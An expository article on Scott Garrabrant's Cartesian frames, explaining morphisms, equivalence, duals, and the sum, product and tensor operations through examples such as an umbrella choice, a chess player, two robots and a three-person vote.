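# Operations on Cartesian frames for composing and decomposing agents

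## Cartesian frames and how they are compared

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of an agent's choice, laid out as a table. Each row is one of the agent's options, each column is a way the agent's surroundings might be, and each cell is the world that results from that combination. The table doesn't specify what kind of thing the agent is, so the agent could be a person, a football team, or one person from Wednesday onwards. Many different tables can describe the same events, depending on where one draws the line between the agent and its surroundings.

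When two tables describe the same events with the line between agent and environment in different places, we need to know how the options in one relate to the options in the other. The question comes up for an agent and a group it belongs to, for an agent and its parts, and for one agent at two different times. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) study how an agent's set of actions changes with the level of description, and how the actions of several agents combine when they work together. The theory defines operations that make new tables out of old ones, as addition and multiplication make new numbers. One operation is for an agent that can choose which of two situations to be in, and another is for two agents who act as a team. Other parts of the theory break a large agent into smaller ones. All of them depend on a way to compare two tables and tell when they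 are equivalent.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, published the framework in October and November 2020 as *Cartesian Frames*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. The paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild followed in September 2021 and presents part of the framework. In an October 2020 talk, also titled *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) traced the theory to game theory, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges inputs and outputs with its environment. Garrabrant was partly motivated by dissatisfaction with models like Hutter's. In the opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects that they take the agent and the environment as given, assume a simple and stable flow of inputs and outputs between them, and commit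 to one way of dividing the world into variables.

A Cartesian frame is a Chu space, an older mathematical object that Garrabrant renamed to go with a new interpretation. Chu spaces are closely tied to linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof uses up, and the operations on frames take their names and symbols (⊕, &, ⊗, ⅋, ⊸) from that logic. Readers can follow the operations without knowing linear logic, though the symbols take some getting used to.

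### The definition, and an umbrella

Let W be a set of possible worlds, where each world is a whole history at whatever level of detail one cares about. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options, E is a set of environments, and the dot is a function that gives a world a · e in W for each option a and environment e.

In an example frame, U, an agent decides without knowing the weather whether to carry an umbrella. The agent has two options, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and there are two environments, "rain" and "sun". The four combinations give four distinct worlds. For example, ur is the world where the agent has an umbrella and it rains.

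| U | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

An option can be a complete policy rather than a single action, which lets a table that doesn't represent time explicitly describe events that unfold in time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the proposer can offer either 6 or 3, the responder has four options, each a row of the table: accept either offer, refuse either offer, accept only the 6, or accept only the 3.

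The ultimatum game also shows that a frame closely resembles a game theory payoff table, except that its cells contain worlds instead of payoffs. A frame describes what the agent could do, but it doesn't include what the agent wants or will do.

The theory also assumes that the agent can choose. Someone who thinks that earlier causes settle everything an agent does may well object that there are no options to put in the rows. The theory includes no argument against this. A frame describes a situation from the viewpoint of something that is deciding, so it is the wrong tool for a system that one does not want to think of in that way.

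### What an agent can guarantee

A set of worlds S stands for a property, namely the one that all the worlds in S share. The set {ur, us} is the property "the agent has an umbrella". S is *ensurable* in C if some option guarantees it whatever the environment:

there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.

In the table, this means at least one row lies entirely inside S. Ensure(C) is the collection of all ensurable sets. In U, the top row makes {ur, us} ensurable and the bottom row does the same for {nr, ns}. Any set that contains an ensurable set is also ensurable, because an agent that can guarantee a property can guarantee anything that follows from it. The four sets of three worlds and W itself are therefore ensurable too, which makes seven in all. The set {ur, nr}, "it rains", is not ensurable, because each row contains a sunny world.

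S is *preventable* if some row contains no world from S, and *controllable* if the agent can both ensure and prevent it. The controllable sets of U are {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, so the agent controls whether it has an umbrella.

Adding one possible environment can remove an agent's control over every set of worlds, even though the agent can still ensure some of those sets. For example, suppose U gains a third column, in which a meteor destroys the earth before the agent is born, so that both rows contain the same world m.

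| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | m |

The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella". But it now controls no sets, because it cannot prevent any set that contains m or ensure any set that leaves m out. Ensurable sets are usually the better measure of what a group or a part of an agent can bring about.

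### Morphisms

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. A *morphism* from C to D is a pair of functions. The function g: A → B turns each option of C into an option of D. The function h: F → E runs the other way, and turns each environment of D into an environment of C. Together they must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every a in A and every f in F.

An option a from the first frame, C, and an environment f from the second, D, do not belong to the same table, so one of them needs translating. Translating a gives a cell in D, and translating f gives a cell in C. Both cells must contain the same world.

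Suppose a driver knows two ways to work, the highway and the river road, and the town is either quiet or busy on any given morning. When the driver discovers a new road to work, the table gains a third row.

| | quiet | busy |
|---|---|---|
| **highway** | h₁ | h₂ |
| **river road** | r₁ | r₂ |
| **new road** | n₁ | n₂ |

There is a morphism from the old frame, with its two rows, to the new one. If g sends each road to itself and h sends each column to itself, the condition holds trivially. There is no morphism from the new frame to the old one, because it would have to send "new road" to one of the old roads, and every world in that old road's row would then have to be n₁ or n₂. Neither old row contains either world.

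If the driver hears on the radio that the town is quiet, the informed driver's table has only the first column. There is again a morphism from the uninformed driver's frame to the informed driver's, in which g sends each road to itself and h sends "quiet" to "quiet". So a morphism can point to an agent with more options or to an agent that faces fewer environments. These are different senses of "stronger", and the existence of a morphism does not distinguish between them.

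Garrabrant interprets morphisms in two ways. In one, a morphism is an interface that lets the agent of C play in the situation of D. The resulting table has C's options as rows and D's environments as columns, and the cell for a and f is a · h(f), which equals g(a) ⋆ f. In the driver example, this corresponds to someone who has never heard of the new road driving through a town that has one. Nothing changes from the agent's side, since every outcome it meets was already in its own table.

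The other reading is strategy-stealing. If there is a morphism from C to D, the agent of D can copy whatever the agent of C would have done. To copy a, it plays g(a). What can happen to it then? For each environment f, the world is g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f), which is a world in row a of the first table. So row g(a) contains no world that row a did not contain already. If row a lies inside some set S, then row g(a) does as well, and it follows that

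if there is a morphism from C to D, then Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D).

In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) uses this fact to justify saying that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

The converse fails, as the following example shows. Two players each put down a coin, and the worlds differ only in whether the coins match. The first table below shows one player's frame, and the second shows an onlooker's.

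| player | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | match | mismatch |
| **tails** | mismatch | match |

| onlooker | coins match | coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| **watch** | match | mismatch |

Neither agent can guarantee anything beyond {match, mismatch}, so the two frames have the same ensurable sets. Yet there is no morphism from the player's frame to the onlooker's. Such a morphism would send both of the player's rows to "watch". It would then have to send the column "coins match" to a column of the player's table with "match" in both rows, and no such column exists. A single function h has to work for all the options at once, so whether a morphism exists depends on how an agent's options relate to one another. Ensurable sets don't capture this because they are determined one option at a time.

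### When two tables count as the same

The names of rows and columns do not matter. If g and h are both bijections, they match the rows of the two tables one to one, and likewise the columns. The morphism is then an *isomorphism*, and the frames are the same table up to relabelling.

This is still too strict for most purposes. Suppose we describe the umbrella agent in more detail, adding two colours of umbrella and a bus that may run late, but keep the same four worlds.

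| | rain | sun, bus on time | sun, bus late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **black umbrella** | ur | us | us |
| **blue umbrella** | ur | us | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | ns |

The first two rows are identical, and so are the last two columns. Merging the duplicates leaves U. This merging is called *biextensional collapse*, and it gives the same result whether the rows or the columns are merged first. Two frames C and D are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic.

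Equivalence depends on which details the worlds in W include. If they included the colour of the umbrella, the first two rows would differ and could not be merged. Two options that lead to the same world in every environment count as one option, so anyone who thinks the difference between them matters has to include it in W.

An equivalent definition uses morphisms and makes proofs easier. C ≃ D exactly when there are morphisms from C to D and from D to C whose composition, in either order, takes every option to a duplicate of itself. The same then holds for environments. This agrees with the first definition. If both tables are collapsed, the only duplicate of a row is the row itself, so the two morphisms are inverse to each other and therefore isomorphisms. Any table is also equivalent to its own collapse, because one morphism can send each row to the merged row that contains it, and the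 other can send each merged row to any of its members.

The clause about duplicates matters here. For example, two people can each hold out a hand or not, and a handshake happens only if both do.

| | no hand | hand |
|---|---|---|
| **no hand** | no handshake | no handshake |
| **hand** | no handshake | handshake |

This frame is not equivalent to the smaller frame that has one row, one column and the single world "no handshake". One morphism goes from the small frame to the large one and picks the top row, and another goes from the large frame to the small one and picks the left column. But the round trip from the large frame takes the bottom row to the top row, and those two rows differ. The frames should not be equivalent, since a handshake is possible only in the large one.

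Equivalent frames have morphisms in both directions, so by the strategy-stealing result they have the same ensurable sets. Equivalent frames are interchangeable for everything that follows, and "the same frame" will usually mean "the same up to equivalence".

### Swapping agent and environment

The definition of a frame treats A and E alike. One can therefore turn any table on its side. The *dual* of C = (A, E, ·), written C\*, is the frame (E, A, ⋆) with e ⋆ a = a · e. Its options are the old environments and its environments are the old options. The dual of U is the frame of the weather:

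| U\* | umbrella | no umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **rain** | ur | nr |
| **sun** | us | ns |

Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame. The operation is philosophically strange when the columns represent what the agent doesn't know, since nobody chooses those. The dual then swaps choice and uncertainty. This is mathematically valid, but whoever applies the theory has to decide whether the agent of a dual frame counts as an agent.

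Taking duals reverses the direction of morphisms. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (h, g) is a morphism from D\* to C\*, because both pairs must satisfy the same equation, with the roles of agent and environment swapped. A change that makes the agent stronger therefore makes the environment weaker.

A frame is not always comparable with its dual. U\* can ensure {ur, nr}, "it rains", and U cannot, so there is no morphism from U\* to U. U can ensure {ur, us} and U\* cannot, so there is no morphism from U to U\* either. Garrabrant used this argument to correct a reader, Rob Bensinger, who had listed the transpose of a two-by-two table among the frames with a morphism to that table.

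If C can ensure S, then C\* cannot prevent it. Otherwise C would have a row entirely inside S and a column entirely outside it, and the world in the cell where they cross would be both inside and outside S. It is also possible that C cannot ensure S and C\* cannot prevent it. In the coin game, for example, the player cannot ensure a match, and the opponent cannot prevent one.

### Six small frames

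A few very small frames come up often, partly because they act in the operations as 0 and 1 do in arithmetic. Four of them have cells, and each cell holds the world that labels its row or column.

| Frame | Options | Environments | Ensurable sets | Meaning for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | one | none | It has no option at all |
| ⊤ | one | none | all sets, even the empty one | Its situation never arises, so every guarantee holds vacuously |
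| 1 | one | one for each world in W | only W | It has no power and can only watch |
| ⊥ | one for each world in W | one | every non-empty set | It picks the world |
| 1_S | one | one for each world in S | S and every larger set | It can only watch, with a promise that the world will be in S |
| ⊥_S | one for each world in S | one | every set that shares a world with S | It picks the world, but only from S |

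The frames pair off as duals: 0 with ⊤, 1 with ⊥, and 1_S with ⊥_S. The last two rows also contain the first four as extreme cases. If S is all of W, then 1_S is 1 and ⊥_S is ⊥; if S is empty, they are ⊤ and 0. Any frame with a single option is equivalent to 1_S, where S is the set of worlds in its one row, and any frame with a single environment is equivalent to ⊥_S for the same reason. (There is also a frame called null, with no options and no environments, whose main role is to be an annoying exception to theorems.)

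Which of these frames an agent has can depend on how much detail the worlds include. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a way to pass from a detailed set of worlds to a coarser one, which keeps the rows and columns and replaces the world in each cell with its coarser description. If the worlds in U specify only whether the agent has an umbrella, the two columns become identical and merge, and U collapses to ⊥, where the agent is all-powerful. If they specify only the weather, the two rows merge instead, and U collapses to 1, where the same agent is powerless. Claims about what an agent can do are therefore always relative to a choice of W. This will matter for teams, because two people combine differently depending on whether their separate contributions are visible in the worlds.

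The bystander frames 1_S give a second definition of ensurable sets that doesn't mention rows or cells. S is ensurable in C exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C. Suppose row a of C lies inside S. Let g send the bystander's single option to a, and let h send each environment e of C to the world a · e, which is in S and so is a column of 1_S. The two translations agree, since both give a · e. Conversely, a morphism from 1_S to C sends the bystander's option to some option of C, and every world in that option's row also appears in the bystander's row, so it is in S. For {ur, us} in U, the morphism sends the bystander's option to "umbrella", rain to ur, and sun to us.

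Two morphisms can be composed by mapping options forward through both and environments backward through both. So if there is a morphism from C to D, any morphism from 1_S to C gives one from 1_S to D, and D's agent can ensure every set that C's agent can. Knowing which morphisms lead into a composite agent's frame is therefore enough to determine what that agent can ensure.

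## Sum and product: who chooses between two situations

The umbrella agent in U neither chooses the weather nor knows what it will be. We can imagine two other agents in the same four worlds. One chooses the weather as well as the umbrella, and the other looks out of the window before deciding. To build them, we split U into its two columns, R and S. In R it is certainly raining, and in S it is certainly sunny.

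| R | rain |
|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur |
| **no umbrella** | nr |

| S | sun |
|---|---|
| **umbrella** | us |
| **no umbrella** | ns |

Garrabrant's second post in the series, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, defines two ways of combining two frames. In the *sum*, the agent chooses which of the two situations it is in, and in the *product*, the environment chooses. The sum and product of R and S give the two agents just described, but neither recovers U.

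### The sum

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. Their sum, C ⊕ D, is the frame (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄), where

a ⋄ (e, f) = a · e for an option a of C, and
b ⋄ (e, f) = b ⋆ f for an option b of D.

A ⊔ B is the *disjoint union* of A and B. It contains every option of C and every option of D, each labeled by the frame it came from, so "umbrella" in R and "umbrella" in S count as two options. E × F is the set of all pairs of one environment from C and one from D. For R and S there is only one such pair.

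| R ⊕ S | (rain, sun) |
|---|---|
| **umbrella, in R** | ur |
| **no umbrella, in R** | nr |
| **umbrella, in S** | us |
| **no umbrella, in S** | ns |

This agent picks the weather. If W contains only these four worlds, the table is ⊥, the frame of an agent that picks the world outright.

The environments of the sum are pairs because each column has to give a world for every row. The world in a row from C depends on an environment of C, and the world in a row from D depends on an environment of D, so each column has to include both, even though each row uses only one.

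R and S are too small to show this properly. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives a better example, in which Rebecca is sitting at a chessboard. Rebecca the chess player is considering which opening to play, and Rebecca the eater is considering putting a plate on the board and having lunch. Each may be too absorbed to think of the other's options. The sum of these two Rebeccas is a third, who can decide whether to play or eat.

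To turn this into tables, suppose Rebecca knows two openings and has brought pie and toast. The opponent may play boldly or cautiously, and may object to the food or share it.

| chess | bold | cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **king's pawn** | k₁ | k₂ |
| **queen's pawn** | q₁ | q₂ |

| lunch | protests | joins in |
|---|---|---|
| **pie** | p₁ | p₂ |
| **toast** | t₁ | t₂ |

| chess ⊕ lunch | bold, protests | bold, joins in | cautious, protests | cautious, joins in |
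|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king's pawn** | k₁ | k₁ | k₂ | k₂ |
| **queen's pawn** | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | q₂ |
| **pie** | p₁ | p₂ | p₁ | p₂ |
| **toast** | t₁ | t₂ | t₁ | t₂ |

Each column describes what the opponent would do in both cases. An opponent who would play boldly and protest at a plate is a different environment from one who would play boldly and join in, even though nobody will find out which one Rebecca faced if she opens with the king's pawn. All four combinations make sense here. In other situations some pairs are impossible, and a later section shows how to remove them.

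### The product

The product C & D exchanges the two constructions. It is the frame (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄), where

(a, b) ⋄ e = a · e for an environment e of C, and
(a, b) ⋄ f = b ⋆ f for an environment f of D.

Now the environment determines which situation arises, so the agent has to be ready for either. Each option is a pair that specifies what to do in C and what to do in D. For R and S there are four pairs, each a policy about umbrellas.

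| R & S | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **(umbrella, umbrella)** | ur | us |
| **(no umbrella, no umbrella)** | nr | ns |
| **(umbrella, no umbrella)** | ur | ns |
| **(no umbrella, umbrella)** | nr | us |

The first two rows are the rows of U. The other two are new, and they require information about the weather, because in one the agent takes an umbrella only if it rains and in the other only if it doesn't. The same pairing appears in game semantics, which interprets logical formulas as games between two players. *Imperative Programs as Proofs via Game Semantics* (2013) explains that a strategy for the game L & N is a strategy for L together with a strategy for N.

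| Frame | Options | Environments | Who or what settles the weather | Can the umbrella depend on the weather? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 2 | the environment | no |
| R & S | 4 | 2 | the environment | yes |
| R ⊕ S | 4 | 1 | the agent | the agent picks both together |

A frame has no separate entry for what an agent sees, so Garrabrant defines observation in terms of the agent's options. A set of worlds S′ is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that agrees with a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S′ and agrees with a₁ whenever it is not. The set {ur, nr}, "it rains", is observable in R & S, and in this sense the agent of R & S "sees the weather". The set is not observable in U, because no row combines ur with ns.

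Garrabrant proves that an agent can observe S′ exactly when its frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one with all its worlds in S′ and one with all its worlds outside S′. The agent of such a product can observe S′ because, for any two of its options (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁), the pair (a₀, b₁) is the required mixture.

For the other direction, suppose S′ is observable and the agent has at least one option. Then no column can have one world in S′ and another outside. If a₀ gave a world inside and a₁ a world outside in the same column, observability would guarantee an option that matches a₁ when its result is in S′ and a₀ when it isn't. In that column, the option's result can't be inside, because it would equal a₁'s world, which is outside, and it can't be outside, because it would equal a₀'s world, which is inside. So each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S′, and we can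 split the table into two by sorting the columns. The product of those two tables has a row for every pair of old options, and observability guarantees that the original table has a row with the same worlds. Merging duplicate rows makes the product and the original table the same.

The argument about columns also shows why R ⊕ S and R & S are such different agents. To control the weather, an agent needs one row with only rainy worlds and one with only sunny worlds, so every column contains both kinds. For the agent to observe the weather, each column must contain only one kind. An agent with at least one possible environment therefore can't both control and observe the same set of worlds.

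The definition covers any means by which the agent's contribution can depend on the weather, so "seeing" is a slightly loose word for it. An agent who leaves for work before dawn and tells a friend to bring an umbrella if it rains has the same table as one who looks out of the window.

### Reading the tables in time

The tables don't represent time, but both operations can naturally be read as a sequence of moves. In a sum, the agent first chooses which situation to be in. The environment then responds to that choice, while the agent simultaneously chooses what to do within the situation. For example, Rebecca chooses chess, the opponent sees this, and then Rebecca chooses her opening at the same time as the opponent chooses a style.

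In a product, the environment chooses the situation, the agent observes the choice, and then both act simultaneously. If the opponent chose between chess and lunch, Rebecca would need both an opening and a dish in mind, and would use the one that fit the choice.

The later mover sees only which situation it is. In the sum of chess and lunch, "bold" is a single entry that applies to both openings, so the opponent's style can depend on whether Rebecca plays chess but not on which pawn she moves. To model an opponent who replies differently to each opening, the chess frame must already have columns that are policies, each giving a reply to every opening.

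### The sum as the weakest agent at least as strong as both

The agent of C ⊕ D can choose C and do whatever C's agent can do, or choose D and do whatever D's agent can do. The sum adds no more power than this requires. In category-theoretic terms, C ⊕ D is the *coproduct* of C and D. The proof takes three steps.

There is a morphism from C to C ⊕ D that sends each option a to itself and each pair of environments (e, f) to e. It satisfies the morphism condition because we defined the sum so that a ⋄ (e, f) equals a · e. There is also a morphism from D to C ⊕ D that sends each option b to itself and each pair (e, f) to f. These two morphisms are the *inclusions*.

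Now take any frame T = (P, Q, •) that has a morphism (g₀, h₀) from C and a morphism (g₁, h₁) from D. We want a morphism (g, h) from C ⊕ D to T. Let g treat each option according to its origin, so that g(a) = g₀(a) and g(b) = g₁(b). Let h send each environment q of T to the pair (h₀(q), h₁(q)). For an option a of C,

a ⋄ h(q) = a · h₀(q) = g₀(a) • q = g(a) • q,

where the first step is the definition of the sum and the second holds because (g₀, h₀) is a morphism. The same calculation works for the options of D, so (g, h) is a morphism.

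It is also the only such morphism. Suppose a morphism from C ⊕ D to T gives (g₀, h₀) when composed with the inclusion of C, and (g₁, h₁) when composed with the inclusion of D. The first condition fixes the first half of every pair h(q) and where the morphism sends each option of C. The second fixes the second half of every pair and where the morphism sends each option of D. Together, the two conditions fix the whole morphism.

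So every agent at least as strong as both C's and D's is also at least as strong as the agent of C ⊕ D. The weakest such agent can still be very strong. R's agent can guarantee each of ur and nr, and S's agent can guarantee each of us and ns, so any agent at least as strong as both must be able to guarantee each of the four worlds.

"Weakest" alone does not determine the frame, though. For example, U is the weakest agent at least as strong as both copies of U in the sum U ⊕ U, since no weaker agent is at least as strong as U. But U ⊕ U has four distinct rows and four distinct columns, because the weather may depend on which copy the agent chooses. There are morphisms in both directions between U and U ⊕ U, yet they are not equivalent. The requirement that exactly one morphism fits rules U out. A single morphism from U to T can't equal two different morphisms from U to T, whereas a morphism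 from U ⊕ U can treat the two copies differently. With that requirement, a coproduct is unique up to isomorphism, according to the *coproduct* entry in nLab, an online encyclopedia of category theory.

By the theorem, there is a morphism from C ⊕ D to T exactly when there is one from C to T and one from D to T. Garrabrant uses this to describe control without mentioning rows. An agent controls a set S′ exactly when there are morphisms to its frame from the bystander frame 1_S′ and from the bystander frame for the remaining worlds. This is equivalent to there being a morphism to its frame from the sum of the two bystanders, which is an agent whose only power is to decide whether the world will be in S′.

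For {ur, us} in U, the sum of the two bystanders has two options and four environments. Each environment pairs an umbrella world with a no-umbrella world. The morphism to U sends the option for S′ to "umbrella" and the other option to "no umbrella". It sends rain to the pair (ur, nr) and sun to (us, ns).

### The product by duality

We could repeat the whole argument for the product, but transposing the tables is quicker. C\* has the options E and D\* has the options F, so C\* ⊕ D\* has the options E ⊔ F and the environments A × B. Transposing that gives the options A × B and the environments E ⊔ F, with the same worlds in the cells. Hence

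C & D = (C\* ⊕ D\*)\*, and likewise C ⊕ D = (C\* & D\*)\*.

These are De Morgan's laws for frames. In logic, the laws make "A and B" equivalent to "not (not A or not B)", and for frames, taking the dual corresponds to "not". *In the beginning was game semantics* gives the same pair of laws for games, where negation swaps the two players.

The ultimatum game has this structure. The proposer offers either 6 or 3, and the proposer's frame is the sum of two one-option frames, one for each offer. In each of these, the environment accepts or refuses. The sum has two options and four environments, which are the responder's four policies. Swapping the table's rows and columns gives the responder's frame, which is the product of "answer an offer of 6" and "answer an offer of 3".

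Taking duals reverses every morphism, so everything proved about the sum holds for the product with the arrows reversed. C & D has morphisms to C and to D, called *projections*; the projection to C keeps the first half of each policy. If a frame T has morphisms to both C and D, then exactly one morphism from T to C & D gives those two morphisms when composed with the projections. The product is thus the strongest agent that is no stronger than C's and no stronger than D's.

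U shows how this works. There is a morphism from U to R and another from U to S, as there was from the uninformed driver's frame to the informed driver's. The theorem then supplies a morphism from U to R & S. It sends "umbrella" to (umbrella, umbrella) and "no umbrella" to (no umbrella, no umbrella), so the agent who doesn't know the weather can be imitated by one who does and ignores it. Putting the morphisms together gives an order of strength:

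U → R & S → R → R ⊕ S, and the same with S in place of R.

R comes above R & S, even though an agent in R is stuck with the rain, because strength in this sense is about guarantees, and R guarantees rain. Somebody who hates rain would much rather be the agent of R & S. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* notes more generally that ruling out environments can rule out good ones, so the stronger agent is not always better off.

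### Identities and other laws

Both operations are commutative and associative up to isomorphism. C ⊕ D and D ⊕ C differ only in the order of the pairs that label the columns. (C ⊕ D) ⊕ G and C ⊕ (D ⊕ G) both have the options of all three frames and a column for every triple of environments, so the grouping makes no difference. The number of columns can grow quickly. A choice among ten situations with two environments each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 columns, because each column must include a response to all ten choices.

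The sum has the identity 0, the frame with no options and one environment. Adding 0 to C adds no rows, and it pairs each column with the single environment of 0, so C ⊕ 0 is C again. The product has the identity ⊤, with one option and no environments, by the same argument on its side. *Cartesian Frames* includes a proof that 0 has exactly one morphism to every frame, which makes it the *initial* object in the language of category theory, and that every frame has exactly one morphism to ⊤, the *terminal* object. (One slide of Garrabrant's talk calls ⊤ initial, which is a slip.)

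Swapping the identities has a more drastic effect. C ⊕ ⊤ has no columns, because there is no environment of ⊤ to complete a pair. It still has at least one row, so it collapses to ⊤. An agent that is free to choose an impossible situation can guarantee anything, vacuously. C & 0 has no rows, because a complete policy needs an option for each situation and the agent has none in 0, however many it has in C. It therefore collapses to 0. This is a reason to be careful about using 0 to model "the agent is never born". The column of identical worlds that the meteor added to U models this without removing the agent's other options.

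### Why the product is an additive operation

The product R & S multiplies the agent's options (2 × 2) and adds the environments (1 + 1). The sum adds the options and multiplies the environments, so the product is the sum seen from the environment's side. Both are called "additive", a term from linear logic, which groups ⊕ with & and puts ⊗ and ⅋ in a second, multiplicative pair. The word "product" comes from category theory, where it refers to the universal property with the projections. Garrabrant admits that the names are confusing.

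A better reason than counting for grouping ⊕ with & is that, in both, only one of the two situations takes place. *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, part I* illustrates the connectives with a restaurant manager and a customer. With &, the customer chooses between two dishes on the menu, so the manager must be able to serve either. With ⊕, the customer orders the surprise and the manager decides which dish it is.

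The multiplicative operations are for situations that both take place. In *A Game Model for Proofs with Costs* (2019), which makes the same distinction, a rule for an additive connective lets one player choose between two ways to continue the game, while a rule for a multiplicative connective splits the game into two independent subgames. For frames, the additive operations describe one agent that ends up in C or in D, while the multiplicative operations describe a team that acts in both.

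## Tensor: two agents acting as a team

The *tensor* of two Cartesian frames, written C ⊗ D, combines their agents into a team. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post of the series, Garrabrant compares it with the sum and the product using a mining robot and a drilling robot. Each robot runs by itself but has an override that lets an AI supervisor take over its decisions. In the sum of the robots' frames, the supervisor chooses which robot to override and then picks that robot's action. In the product, something in the supervisor's environment, such as its human operator, chooses which robot the supervisor controls. In both cases the other robot keeps running by itself. In the tensor, the supervisor controls both robots at once and can make them work together.

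Suppose the mining robot can dig or haul, the drilling robot can bore or idle, and the worlds differ only in what the two robots do. For example, db is the world where the mining robot digs and the drilling robot bores.

| mining robot | drill bores | drill idles |
|---|---|---|
| **dig** | db | di |
| **haul** | hb | hi |

| drilling robot | miner digs | miner hauls |
|---|---|---|
| **bore** | db | hb |
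| **idle** | di | hi |

Each robot is the other's whole environment here, so the drilling robot's table is the mining robot's table transposed.

The three supervisors differ in how far they can narrow down the result. With the sum, a supervisor that takes the mining robot and digs guarantees that the result is db or di, and no other option narrows it to fewer than two worlds. With the product, the supervisor needs an order ready for each robot. If the orders are "dig" and "bore", the result may be db, di or hb, which rules out only hi. With the tensor, the supervisor gives both orders and guarantees db.

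### Building the definition

Let Alice be an agent with the frame C = (A, E, ·) and Bob an agent with the frame D = (B, F, ⋆). We want the frame of the two acting as a team. The team chooses both what Alice does and what Bob does, so its options are the pairs (a, b) in A × B.

An environment for the team must determine a world for every pair (a, b). If that environment is fixed and Bob chooses b, everything outside Alice is settled, so Alice faces one of the environments in E. The team's environment therefore includes a function h: B → E that maps each of Bob's choices to an environment for Alice. If Alice then chooses a, the world is a · h(b).

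We could also have started with Bob. Once Alice has chosen a, Bob faces one of the environments in F, which gives a function g: A → F and the world b ⋆ g(a). The pair (a, b) should lead to the same world whichever person we start with, so g and h have to agree:

a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a), for every a in A and every b in B.

We have met this equation before. The dual D\* has the options F and the environments B, so a morphism from C to D\* consists of a function from A to F and a function from B to E that satisfy exactly this condition. An environment for the team is a morphism from C to D\*. Writing hom(C, D\*) for the set of all such morphisms, we get

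C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D\*), ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) = a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a).

For the robots, D\* is the mining robot's own frame, so the team's environments are the morphisms from that frame to itself. Because each of the four worlds appears in only one cell, a morphism must send every option and every environment to itself. That leaves only one morphism, so the tensor has four rows and one column, and its agent picks the world.

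The formula is older than Cartesian frames. Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues (1999) give the same definition in *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* and use it to match the proofs in one part of linear logic one-to-one with certain transformations between Chu spaces. *Games semantics for linear logic* (Lafont and Streicher, 1991) had already described such tables as games, with strategies for rows and "co-strategies" for columns. Garrabrant's reading of the tensor as a team is informal. The derivation above makes it plausible, but a stronger test is to check whether the formula gives the right table for a team whose table we already know.

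If Alice and Bob each have at least one option, the team C ⊗ D is at least as strong as C ⊕ D, an agent who can choose which of them to be. A supervisor that controls both robots can leave one on a fixed setting and steer the other, which is roughly what the supervisor in the sum does. The corresponding morphism from C ⊕ D to C ⊗ D uses a default option a₀ for Alice and b₀ for Bob. It sends each option a of Alice's to (a, b₀), each option b of Bob's to (a₀, b), and each environment (g, h) of the team to the pair (h(b₀), g(a₀)). For an option a of Alice's, the sum and the tensor both give a · h(b₀), and the same check works for Bob's options.

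### Jack, Kate and Luke vote

Jack, Kate and Luke vote simultaneously on whether to have a party. A world is a list of the people who vote for the party, so there are eight worlds: none, J, K, L, JK, JL, KL and JKL. The worlds don't yet specify whether the party takes place. The column headings show who else votes for the party.

| Jack | nobody | K | L | K and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | J | JK | JL | JKL |
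| **against** | none | K | L | KL |

| Kate | nobody | J | L | J and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | K | JK | KL | JKL |
| **against** | none | J | L | JL |

Luke's frame has the same shape, and his environment is whatever Jack and Kate do. If the tensor describes teams, then the team of Jack and Kate should be Luke's frame with the agent and environment swapped.

A morphism from Jack's frame to the dual of Kate's consists of a function g from Jack's two options to Kate's four environments and a function h from Kate's two options to Jack's four environments. The 16 candidates for g and 16 for h give 256 pairs, most of which are not morphisms.

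If both vote for the party, the resulting world must appear in Jack's row "for" and in Kate's row "for", so it contains both J and K and is either JK or JKL.

Suppose the world is JK when both vote for the party. In Kate's row "for", JK appears only in column "J", so g sends Jack's vote for the party to that column. In Jack's row "for", JK appears only in column "K", so h sends Kate's vote for the party there. If Jack votes for and Kate against, Kate's column "J" gives the world J. J appears in Jack's row "for" only under "nobody", so h must send Kate's vote against to "nobody". If Kate votes for and Jack against, Jack's column "K" gives the world K, so by the same argument g must send Jack's vote against to "nobody". When both vote against, both tables give "none", so the tables agree in every case, and g and h form a morphism.

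If the world is JKL instead, the same steps work with Luke added to every column and every world. That gives a second morphism, and there are no others.

| Jack ⊗ Kate | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **both for** | JK | JKL |
| **Jack for, Kate against** | J | JL |
| **Jack against, Kate for** | K | KL |
| **both against** | none | L |

This is the dual of Luke's frame, up to the order of the rows and columns. Its two columns are Luke's two votes, even though Luke does not appear in the definition of the tensor.

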